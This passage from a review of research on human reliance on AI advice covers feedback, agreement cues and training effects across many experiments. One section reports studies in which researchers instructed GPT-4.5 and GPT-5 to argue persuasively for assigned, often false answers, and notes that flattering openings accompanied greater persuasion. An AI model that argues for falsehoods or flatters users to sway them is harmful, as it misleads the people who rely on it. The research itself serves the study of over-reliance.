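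The same reaction to feedback could therefore have produced both results. Suppose people tend to switch between the algorithm and their own judgement after a wrong prediction. The algorithm is wrong in 30% of cases and guessing is wrong in 50%, so over time these people would use the algorithm in 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%, of cases. Those who began by using it 90% of the time would use it less, and those who began at 25% would use it more, even though neither group had learned which method was better. Filiz's students levelled off lower, at about 51%, but that is closer to 63% than to the 100% that would have earned them the most.

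Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested comparative feedback in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, with an AI's answer, and then with one of six added features. For 18 participants, the feature was a chart comparing their performance with the AI's over the course of the task. Their accuracy improved, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant, although the abstract calls it significant. Their trust in the AI fell, but the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about whether the fall was significant. With only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

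A chart of overall scores may also have been the wrong kind of help, because participants needed to know which of the AI's answers to doubt. Across all six groups, participants who were initially wrong corrected their answer in 42% of cases where the AI was right, while those who were initially right gave up their answer in 46% of cases where the AI was wrong. Eighteen other participants saw how confident the AI was in each answer, and their accuracy did improve significantly.

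### Why overconfidence survives feedback

Filiz's team thinks feedback worked by correcting students' inflated opinion of their own forecasting. This is plausible, but the team measured only how often students delegated, not how well they thought they could forecast.

Overconfidence seems to make people neglect good advice. In another of Arkes's experiments, participants chose which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 years. They knew that choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball used this rule less and did worse, yet were more confident in their answers. But the experiment didn't manipulate confidence, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

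Sieck and Arkes therefore tried to reduce overconfidence directly. In their first experiment, 114 students played lawyers predicting whether potential jurors would support letting a terminally ill patient end their life. The jurors were real respondents to a national survey, and students saw five facts about each, such as age and religious attendance. About half of the students could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, and they knew the equation had been right 77% of the time on earlier data.

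Some students learned the correct answer after each of the first 120 cases, and others didn't. Nobody got feedback on the last 60 cases, which tested whether the earlier feedback had a lasting effect. The figures are for students who could use the equation.

| Last 60 cases | No earlier feedback | Earlier outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation's prediction | 43% | 30% |
| Average confidence | 77% | 76% |
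| Correct predictions | 65% | 65% |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they looked. The equation was right on 74% of new cases, so both groups would probably have done better by following it every time.

Students then estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received feedback estimated 49%, and the others 61%. Both groups had actually been right in only about a quarter of these cases. Feedback made the students a little less overconfident in hindsight, but not enough to make them use the equation more.

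In the second experiment, all 148 paid participants received outcome feedback on the first 120 cases. Every 40 cases, the researchers asked some of them whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. In the last 60 cases, these people looked at the equation more often, although they were no less overconfident. They may simply have got used to looking at it. A chart of each person's accuracy and average confidence, shown before the last 60 cases, made no difference.

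The third experiment made the chart harder to ignore. Seventy-five students judged 60 cases without the equation or any outcome feedback. Half of them then saw the chart and had to recall both figures and work out how far to adjust their confidence. These students looked at the equation in 68% of cases when it became available, compared with 48% for the others, and got more predictions right (68% against 64%).

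These results suggest that people don't reliably work out an accurate score from a long series of individual outcomes. Even when they are given the score, they may not take it in unless they have to use it. Filiz's students saw their running total 40 times, in euros they would take home, which may have made it harder to overlook.

### Outcome feedback compared with explanations

Outcome feedback can also increase reliance without a running comparison. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, tested this in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, as in Yin's experiments, but used a slider to show how likely a couple was to want a second date.

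Participants first predicted on their own whether each of 12 couples had matched, with the first two couples for practice. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's prediction for each, and could revise their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time. About half of the participants learned after each revision whether the couple had matched. The researchers also varied whether participants saw no explanation, a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, or a chart of the factors behind each prediction.

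Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects that were not consistently significant. Feedback reduced prediction errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, but by only 0.05 in the second, which was not significant. Explanations did not significantly affect errors.

Ahn and colleagues investigated why accuracy improved less than reliance. They found that feedback made people's reactions to the advice more extreme. The share of people's predictions that moved past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. They argue that both reactions reduced the benefit of the advice.

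However, moving past the AI's prediction could still help. In their data, the benefit grew until people had moved about twice the distance to the AI's prediction, then declined. This may partly reflect how the researchers measured error. Suppose an AI says a match is 70% likely, and such couples do match 70% of the time. Someone who also answers 70% will be off by 42 points on average, while someone who answers 100% will be off by only 30. But the bonus depended on squared errors, which penalise large misses more heavily, so answering 100% would earn less. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy may therefore have come from bolder predictions.

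Feedback may have done more than change how much people relied on the AI. Among predictions with the same weight of advice, those made with feedback improved slightly more. People may have become better at choosing when to follow the AI, or they may have learned something about speed dating.

### After advice that makes things worse

Ahn's team also examined how people reacted when following the AI had made their estimates less accurate. Suppose someone puts the chance of a match at 30%, sees that the AI says 70%, and moves to 60%. If the couple turns out not to match, a person who gets feedback learns that their first estimate was better.

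After bad advice from the AI, people with feedback gave its next prediction less weight, and their own next prediction was less accurate. People without feedback, who couldn't know that the advice had hurt them, did not reduce their reliance. But their next predictions also tended to be less accurate, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The feedback group's loss of accuracy may therefore not have come entirely from their reaction to the bad advice.

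The researchers also conclude that reliance generally grew over time with feedback. They base this on the finding that people who gave the AI more weight than others did in one case tended to do so again in the next. This shows that each person's reliance was consistent, but not that it increased.

How long a person should rely less on an AI after an error depends on how confident they were in their earlier estimate of its accuracy. In the beta-binomial model, someone who believes that an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten trials, lowers their estimate to 73% after one error. It takes four correct answers in a row to bring the estimate back to 80%. If the person counts each error twice, the estimate drops to 67% and takes eight correct answers in a row to recover. An AI that is right 80% of the time seldom gives eight correct answers in a row, so this person's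 estimate will usually stay too low.

Someone who reacts only to the latest result rejects the AI's advice after an error and returns to it after the next success. Ahn's analysis covers only the case immediately after the harmful advice, so its result could reflect either a brief reaction like this or a lasting loss of confidence.

Performance may also recover after an AI error even when trust doesn't, as in Peters and Scharlau's experiment. A user who still rates the AI poorly may already be using its advice well.

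### Getting better at the task

Outcome feedback can also make people better at the task, as practice may have done for Tse's students, and so justify relying on the AI less. Suppose a vet who is right 60% of the time works with an AI that is right 70% of the time, and at first accepts all its advice. After feedback on several hundred X-rays, the vet is right 75% of the time and starts to work alone. A researcher who looked only at reliance would see it fall from 100% to zero and probably call this algorithm aversion, even though the vet's accuracy rose from 70% to 75%.

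How much people learn from feedback after each decision depends on the task. Sieck and Arkes cite an experiment in which people who had studied 240 fictitious patients diagnosed new ones more accurately than people who had studied 80. They also cite a 1973 experiment in which outcome feedback made people worse at a task with several uncertain clues. In Sieck and Arkes's own first experiment, students without the equation got 62% of the last 60 cases right if they had received feedback and 61% if they hadn't.

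Filiz's students could not have become better than the algorithm, because it already made the best use of the available information. The five who worked out the forecasts themselves could expect to do as well as the algorithm if they made no mistakes. Filiz's team counts their refusal to delegate as algorithm aversion, because the calculations were tedious and easy to get wrong. In terms of accuracy, though, these students came closer to reproducing the algorithm's advice than to ignoring it.

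Learning about the task can also distort the weight of advice. Ahn's participants made all their first predictions before receiving any feedback, so those predictions couldn't reflect what they learned later. Suppose someone first gave a couple a 50% chance of matching, then learned from other couples that matches are rare. The AI says 70%, and the person settles on 35%. The weight of advice is −0.75, as if the person had deliberately rejected the AI's advice, even though the advice may have kept the final estimate from being even lower.

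The extreme reactions that Ahn's team found may therefore come partly from people learning about speed dating. Researchers could check this by asking for a new unaided prediction just before showing each piece of advice, or by mixing in blocks of cases without AI help, as Tejeda's team did. Either method would show whether people's own judgement had improved, and so whether a change in their reliance was justified.

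## Reliance when no feedback arrives

A college that turns down an applicant on an AI's recommendation never learns how that student would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, list this among several situations where users can't check an AI's advice against the outcome. With a long-term investment, the outcome may not be known for years. Users still have to decide how much to rely on the AI, and the most obvious evidence they have is whether it agrees with them.

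### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Lu and Yin asked 301 people recruited online to predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's advice, as in Yin's earlier experiments, but didn't tell them how accurate they or the model had been. For each of the first 20 dates, most people in a pilot study had given the same answer and felt sure of it. That answer was right for 14 of the 20.

Each participant worked with one of three equally accurate models. All three were right on 14 of the 20 dates, but they agreed with the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All participants then saw the same predictions for ten more dates, which people in the pilot had felt unsure about.

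On those ten dates, people switched to their model's answer significantly more often if it had agreed with them the most than if it had agreed the least. Those whose model had agreed the most also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. Reliance rose on both wrong and right predictions, so agreement mainly changed how much people relied on the model.

The model that people relied on most could add little to their own judgement, because it repeated all six of the majority's mistakes. The model they relied on least was right on all six of those dates, so whenever it agreed with the majority, both were right. When it disagreed, it was wrong half the time.

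### How agreement misleads a confident user

Suppose a vet feels sure about 20 X-rays but has read only 12 correctly. One AI reads 18 correctly, including all eight that the vet got wrong. Another AI makes the same eight mistakes as the vet.

| | Agrees with the vet | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate AI | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| AI with the vet's mistakes | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

If the vet treats these confident readings as correct, the better AI will seem right half the time and the worse one will seem always right. The vet will then reject the advice that could have corrected eight errors.

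Agreement is a weak guide even when the two make independent errors. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for a choice between two answers. If the user is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, they agree with probability:

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A vet who is right 60% of the time will agree with a 70% accurate AI on 54% of images and with a 90% accurate one on 58%. The vet would need well over a thousand images with each AI to detect that difference reliably. For a vet who is right 90% of the time, the figures are 66% and 82%. Less accurate users therefore have more need of a good AI but more trouble recognising one from how often it agrees with them. Even a perfect AI would agree with the first vet on only 60% of images, so agreement alone can never show that an AI is better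 than its user.

Users who judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them can do better by giving more weight to the cases where they feel sure. Someone who is 80% confident in an answer can infer that an adviser who disagrees has a 20% chance of being right, while someone who is guessing learns almost nothing about the adviser. This works only if people are right more often when they feel sure.

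### When a score becomes available

Lu and Yin repeated their experiment with 466 other people, but after the first 20 dates they told participants that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, this accuracy figure significantly affected how much people relied on the model, and their earlier agreement with the model did not.

Among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those whose model had often disagreed with them relied on it slightly more than the others, but the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves, which would have been reasonable. Someone who agreed with an 80% accurate model on only half of the cases could have been right on at most 70% of all cases, while someone who agreed with it on 80% could have been right on all of them.

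In a third experiment, Lu and Yin gave 402 people no feedback and varied how sure they felt when the model agreed with them and when it disagreed. Disagreement on cases people felt sure about reduced their reliance only if they had also felt sure in most of the cases where the model agreed with them. Otherwise, it had no detectable effect. People who are unsure of most of their own answers may therefore miss a sign that the model is unreliable. But the researchers had to drop almost a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable, so this result is less secure than the first two.

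### Learning about human advisers without feedback

Some earlier research on human advisers is more encouraging. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion but quickly formed a view of each adviser's quality. Advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

Participants in that research guessed when historical events had happened, and saw an adviser's estimate and a range of possible years. They could adapt to an adviser's quality without learning the true dates, according to Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Yaniv and Kleinberger thought they might have used three cues:

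- A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, suggests that the adviser doesn't know.
- An absurd estimate, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, shows ignorance.
- A close estimate, such as 1778, may jog the person's own memory enough to confirm that the adviser knows the subject.

These cues require either an adviser who admits uncertainty or a user who already knows something about the answer.

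Pescetelli and Yeung tested learning without feedback more directly. Their 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone would be right about 71% of the time. Participants then heard an opinion from one of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, and gave a final answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual trials.

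Over 500 trials, the more accurate advisers influenced people more, whether or not participants received feedback. Feedback made no significant difference, although with 23 people in each group the researchers could have missed a moderate one. Participants without feedback had favourable conditions for learning which advisers were accurate, since they were usually right themselves and the advisers' errors were independent of theirs.

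The second experiment, with another 46 people, removed that independence. As before, two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, but within each pair one agreed with the participant's first answer on 80% of trials and the other on 60%. Participants who had feedback trusted the accurate advisers more, while those without it gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, regardless of accuracy.

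One of the inaccurate advisers agreed with participants on 79% of the trials they had got right and 83% of those they had got wrong. Her agreement was therefore a slight sign that they were wrong, but without feedback they had little chance of noticing this.

Participants' decisions reflected advisers' accuracy slightly better than their ratings did. Without feedback, accurate advisers still influenced participants' answers somewhat more than inaccurate ones did, though agreement had a larger effect. Participants may have detected the difference in accuracy through their own confidence, because they tended to feel surer when they were right, and accurate advisers agreed with them more often on those trials.

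### Chatbots that were wrong every time

A chatbot gives users more to judge than a bare prediction, because they can question it and look for flaws in its argument. But a chatbot can also make a wrong answer sound convincing. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how these conversations affect reliance.

In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Each question had two possible answers, and students rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, and students got 49% right.

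Students then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. The adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had instructed it to argue for an assigned answer even if it was false. They warned students that the adviser might not always be correct. After each conversation, students answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

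The first four conversations established the chatbot's record. They covered four questions that the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. A helpful chatbot argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, a mixed one in two, and an unhelpful one in none.

The fifth conversation tested how much the student relied on the chatbot. It covered a question on which the student had felt very unsure, and the chatbot always argued against the student's first answer. The chatbot was right for about half of the students, regardless of its record. The researchers measured persuasion as the share of students who chose the chatbot's answer in the end. Because average confidence was only 21%, they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

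Experiment 2 used the same procedure with 128 other students but never showed them the correct answers.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all four | 95% | 90% |
| Right in two | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong in all four | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded significantly more students than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

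Feedback helped students decide which chatbot to follow, but it didn't help them judge individual answers. In the final conversation of Experiment 1, the chatbot persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. Students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

### Why four wrong answers made no difference

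Students relied on the chatbot heavily from the start, although the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved helpful. Without feedback, their reliance didn't change over the conversations. When students received feedback, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded 56% of those it disagreed with in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth.

Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations, the helpful chatbot persuaded students who disagreed with it 83% of the time, and the unhelpful one 53%. The gap was already there in the first conversation, before either chatbot had a track record, so students were probably reacting to weak arguments for false answers. But resisting a false claim did not make them more sceptical of the chatbot. Jones's team suggests that they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not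 to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

Their ratings afterwards partly reflected these errors. Students without feedback gave the helpful chatbot 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0 on a seven-point scale of how often it had said incorrect things. Yet the two chatbots were equally persuasive in the final conversation.

The design also removed the cue that Lu and Yin's participants had used. Every chatbot agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, always on questions the student had felt sure about, so agreement could not help a student tell the helpful chatbot from the unhelpful one. Confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. If users were usually right when they felt sure, a chatbot that was always wrong would keep contradicting them, and they might well notice.

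### Random assignment and one-line hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also tested whether conversation mattered. Half of the students talked with the chatbot, and the others saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct.

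The final question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot or hint always gave the wrong answer, so any student it persuaded was over-relying on it.

| | Feedback, helpful record | Feedback, unhelpful record | No feedback, helpful record | No feedback, unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
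| Persuaded by hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

The main result held. The chatbot's record made a large difference when students received feedback, but without feedback the gap between 38% and 48% was not significant. Hints persuaded far fewer people, but feedback on the hints' record had a similar effect. Students therefore seem to have learned how far to trust the source, as they might with any signal, and the conversation itself made the advice more persuasive.

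Conversation also gave students a chance to catch errors. In the first four rounds without feedback, when the chatbot disagreed with students, it persuaded them of true answers 81% of the time and false answers 48% of the time. Hints persuaded them of true and false answers about equally often (25% and 32%).

In one condition, the chatbot was right four times and then wrong, which is closer to the chatbots people use every day than one that is always wrong. Feedback made over-reliance worse in this condition. Among students who had seen the chatbot's earlier answers confirmed, it talked 67% out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Each group had at least 39 students, so a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The students who got feedback had reason to trust the chatbot, since they had just learned that it was right about two things on which they had been confidently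 wrong. But they couldn't tell from its record which answer would be wrong.

### Chatbots compared with human advisers

Experiment 4 used adults recruited online instead of students, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. Some participants talked with the chatbot and others with another participant, whom the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. All 263 decision-makers received feedback, and this time they had felt equally sure about the opening questions and the final one.

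| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded by the chatbot in the fifth | Persuaded by the human in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all four | 90% | 51% |
| Right in two | 55% | 45% |

The chatbot's record mattered a great deal, but the human advisers' records made no significant difference. The humans often didn't know the subject, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. Poor explanations may have kept them from getting credit for being right. The comparison therefore doesn't show how people would treat a human expert.

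People appeared better at telling right advice from wrong when it came from a human rather than a chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when the advice was right and 33% when it was wrong, a gap of 32 percentage points. The chatbot persuaded 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a gap of 15 points that narrowly missed significance.

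The results again suggest that reliance on chatbots starts high. When the chatbot disagreed with people in their first conversation, it persuaded 83% of them, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in chatbots over time but don't gain it. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the chatbot was usually right in the first conversation but only half the time in the last. When the researchers compared conversations in which it was equally likely to be right, the share of people persuaded rose significantly, from 74% to 90%, although another way of adjusting for the difference in accuracy gave a less certain result.

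### Still misled with feedback

In Experiment 1, students who had seen the unhelpful chatbot fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and 61% still ended up with its answer. Whether this was careless depends on what they believed beforehand. On the researchers' scale, 21% confidence means about a 60% chance of being right. In the beta-binomial model, a student who starts out believing that chatbots are right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen 20 answers, still estimates the chatbot's accuracy at 67% after four errors and should follow it. A student who held the same belief half as firmly would drop to 57% and should keep their own answer.

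Students also couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. They thought honest mistakes were about as likely as someone having instructed it to mislead them. These explanations call for different responses, because users can watch for the subjects on which an AI makes mistakes, but an AI set up to mislead them may be wrong on the questions that matter most.

Some features of the conversations were associated with persuasion whether or not the chatbot was right. Pooling the four experiments, Jones's team found that people who disagreed with the chatbot had about 2.5 times the odds of adopting its answer when its opening message flattered them. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

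The evidence about missing feedback comes only from students at one US university, since everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and five short conversations in one sitting may not show how people behave over months of use. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, could have answered the questions correctly without the researchers' restrictions. Current chatbots rarely give advice as bad as the unhelpful chatbot's, so relying on them from the start is often sensible. The experiments show that people without feedback or sound knowledge of their own can miss a long run of errors, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

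### Confidence after using generative AI

Much of what people ask chatbots to do has no single right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch studied one such task, planning events like a camping trip or a staff retreat. In their first study, 200 people each wrote four plans and could ask to see a plan that GPT-4 had produced beforehand. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before starting each plan and again after submitting it.

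People asked for the AI's plan more often when they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. Afterwards, those who had asked for it were more confident in the AI than before, and those who had declined it were more confident in themselves. Making the choice therefore seemed to strengthen the confidence that had led to it, although nobody had yet judged the plans.

People who chose to see the advice may have differed from those who didn't, so the second study, with 300 people, randomly assigned who saw it. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves, and their confidence rose more when their own plan closely resembled the AI's. Agreement with the AI poses a different problem here than in Lu and Yin's experiments, where people compared the AI's answer with one they had already given. When someone builds a plan from the AI's text, the two agree because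 one came from the other.

The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they often failed to check the AI's text thoroughly and missed the omission. Some of their added confidence may have been justified, because a reader can see that a plan is sensible before the event. But a reader can notice a missing step only by already knowing that it belongs there.

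## Experiments that combine or compare training and feedback

Most experiments on reliance vary either training or feedback, so they can't show which helps more or whether people who have had one still gain from the other. A few vary both or compare them directly, mostly using advice from statistical rules and simulated algorithms.

### How rarely researchers vary either one

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamines 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of how well people perform with AI help. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies gave any participants outcome feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't. The paper also cites a review of 124 studies, only six of which offered outcome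 feedback.

Berger's team then compared the studies that gave feedback with those that didn't. They measured synergy, the number of standard deviations by which a person with an AI outperforms whichever of the two does better alone. Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, but the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger in studies that also explained the AI's advice, where synergy averaged −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

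The researchers conclude that explanations help only when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but only 24 of the 370 results they analysed came from people who received both explanations and feedback, and studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Ahn's team ran experiments that assigned feedback and explanations at random, and found that explanations had no significant effect on errors.

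Some recent experiments vary feedback but give everyone the same training. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), for example, all participants read the same written tutorial, but only some learned after each question whether they and the AI had been right. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better tutorial would have made the feedback unnecessary.

### Practice on hard cases

Researchers at the University of New South Wales varied both practice and feedback in an experiment with 162 psychology students. The students watched 300 dots move across a screen and judged whether the ones moving together were heading left or right. On easy images, 20% or 25% of the dots moved together, and on hard ones 1% or 2% did. Students could press a key and wait one second for an algorithm's recommendation. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both kinds of image.

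Working alone, students in these experiments were typically right on about 95% of easy images and 52% of hard ones, which is barely better than guessing. When the two kinds are equally common, three simple policies give these results:

| Policy | Easy images | Hard images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the algorithm | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| Always follow the algorithm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
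| Use it only on hard images | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

A student who knew only the two overall scores would ignore the algorithm and lose nine percentage points. To find the best policy, students had to know how badly they did on hard images.

All the students practised on 80 easy images, and about half then practised on 80 hard ones. During practice, they learned after each answer whether it was right, and saw their score at the end of each block. The main task had 480 images in six blocks, without feedback on individual images. After each block, about half of the students saw their scores on easy and hard images and how often they had asked for the algorithm's help.

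| Share of images on which students asked for help | Practised on easy images only | Practised on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 8% | 8% |
| Hard images | 30% | 40% |
| All images, with block scores | 15% | 27% |
| All images, without block scores | 24% | 21% |

Practice on hard images made students ask for help more often on those images, but not on easy ones, where they didn't need it. The practice didn't seem to make them better at seeing the motion, and they more likely learned how poor their own judgement was.

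The change was too small to improve accuracy much. Following the algorithm on a hard image raises the chance of a right answer from 52% to 70%, so asking for help on ten more hard images in every hundred adds only about two right answers. The two training groups did about equally well in the main task.

Block scores had no overall effect on how often students asked for help. Students who had practised on both easy and hard images asked slightly more often if they saw the scores, but the difference was not significant. Students who had practised only on easy images asked less often if they saw the scores. The researchers suggest that these students used the scores to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. The test for this group appears to count each student twice, once for easy images and once for hard ones, so this decrease is less certain than it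 looks.

Like other summary feedback on final decisions, the scores mixed students' own answers with the algorithm's. A student who asked for help on half of the hard images and got 52% of the rest right would see a score of about 61%, which would make the algorithm's advantage look half as large as it is.

Students averaged 95% on easy images and 61% on hard ones, or 78% overall. They therefore gained about half of what the best policy would have given them.

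### Good reliance that the usual measure misses

The usual measure of discrimination, the gap between how often people agree with right and wrong recommendations, would not detect what these students learned. If their errors are independent of the algorithm's, a student who ignores the algorithm will agree with 73.5% of its right recommendations and 26.5% of its wrong ones, a gap of 47 points. A student who follows the best policy will agree with 97.5% of the right ones and 52.5% of the wrong ones, a gap of 45 points.

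Accuracy rises by nine points even though discrimination falls slightly, because the algorithm is equally accurate on both kinds of image. The student still can't recognise the algorithm's mistakes on hard images, but relies on it where their own judgement is worse. Researchers can detect this only by reporting reliance separately for each kind of case.

The students' behaviour fits this description. On hard images, those who asked for a recommendation usually accepted it, whether or not it was right. On easy images, they accepted nearly all the right recommendations and were more willing to reject the wrong ones.

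The same researchers had found similar selectivity in an earlier experiment, in which 55 students looked for cancer in mammograms. The students practised only on easy images. During the test, an algorithm marked some images as cancerous, and 70% of those marks were right. The marks hardly affected accuracy on easy images but raised it by 13 points on hard ones. Students got only 59% of the marked hard images right, though they would have got about 70% right by accepting every mark. All the students had the same practice, so the experiment doesn't show what practice contributed.

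Seeing the algorithm make mistakes didn't clearly discourage students from using it. The researchers looked at 73 students in the later dot experiments who had asked for help during the first 20 trials on an easy image, where they could usually tell whether the advice was right. Those who had seen a larger share of mistakes did not show the sharp fall in later requests that algorithm aversion would predict. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, the students knew from the start that the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time.

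### Telling people the best policy

Students might not have thought of using the algorithm on every hard image, so the researchers tested whether telling them to do so would help, in an experiment with 65 other students. Everyone practised on both kinds of image, and the block scores now included the algorithm's score on each kind. Before the main task, about half of the students read that nobody in the previous experiment had scored above 65% on hard images, and that using the algorithm for those images could give them 70%. After each block, this group also saw how much better or worse they would have done on hard images by following the advice.

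| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for help on hard images | 47% | 56% |
| Asked for help on easy images | 11% | 17% |
| Correct on hard images | 63% | 65% |
| Correct on easy images | 95% | 92% |

None of these differences was significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If students varied as much as in the previous experiment, a comparison of about 33 people with 32 could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 20 points or more in requests on hard images.

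Only one result suggests that the hint helped. Students earned a bonus if they scored above 65% on hard images in at least two blocks and did well enough on easy ones. Equal numbers in the two groups earned it, but those with the hint passed 65% in an average of 4.2 blocks, compared with 3.3 for the others. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data, and it seems to cover only the 50 students who earned the bonus.

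Students in both groups asked for help on hard images more often as the task went on. They also asked for help more often than students in the previous experiment, but the researchers had changed both the bonus and the feedback, so either could explain the difference.

### Comparative feedback or a description

Davis and Kottemann separated feedback from instruction more cleanly in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*. They offered 157 people the recommendations of a simple rule for planning a factory's production. Participants received feedback comparing their results with what the rule would have earned them, a description of how much the rule improved performance, both, or neither. Without either, people underestimated the rule and did far worse than it did.

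Comparative feedback made people rate the rule as more useful, follow it more and perform better. The description made people follow the rule more on two measures, but had no significant overall effect on their performance or on how useful they found the rule. The description improved performance only among people who received no feedback.

Describing the rule's performance and giving comparative feedback seem to partly substitute for each other. Someone who has seen what the rule would have earned them gains little from reading that it works well. The researchers recommend a description mainly where comparative feedback isn't feasible.

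The feedback also included the person's own record, which the description lacked. Someone who reads that a rule performs well may still believe they can do better. Likewise, in the stock price experiment by Tse and colleagues, the algorithms' stated errors had little effect on students who hadn't practised. Comparative feedback may therefore have worked better because it contained more information, not because it came during the task.

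Participants were right to follow the rule more often in this task, because it performed far better than they did. The result doesn't show that comparative feedback helps people recognise when a rule is wrong. It also doesn't show that every kind of feedback increases reliance, since Arkes's participants followed a good rule less when they learned only the outcome of each case.

### Hints work early and feedback works late

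The length of an experiment can determine whether instruction or feedback looks better. In *Probability matching in risky choice*, Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012) paid people for each correct prediction of the roll of a ten-sided die with seven sides of one colour and three of another. Always choosing the more common colour gives 70% correct on average, but many people choose it only about seven times in ten, a pattern psychologists call probability matching, which gives 58%.

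The task involves no adviser, but it resembles a choice that users of AI advice often face. A person who could only guess without the AI should follow every recommendation if the AI is right 70% of the time. Many people instead sometimes overrule the AI, hoping to catch its mistakes.

In the longer of two experiments, 100 students predicted 300 rolls. As a hint, some first read a description of both strategies and were asked which would win more money. Some saw the result of each roll, and others saw no results until the end.

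- In the first 50 rolls, students with the hint chose the common colour 83% of the time, and those without it 77%. Feedback made no significant difference.
- In the last 50 rolls, students with feedback chose it 87% of the time, and those without feedback 78%. The hint no longer made a significant difference.

The shorter experiment, with 123 students, used 50 rolls of a real die. The hint raised choices of the common colour from 7.9 to 8.3 in every ten, while feedback had no significant effect. A researcher who ran only this experiment might conclude that instruction works and feedback doesn't. The typical study that Berger and colleagues examined was even shorter.

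Students learned nothing new about the die from feedback, because they already knew how many sides had each colour. Newell and colleagues suggest that seeing results prompted students to try other strategies until they found a better one. But feedback also gradually helped students who had recognised the best strategy from the hint, so knowing that strategy was apparently not enough to make them stick to it.

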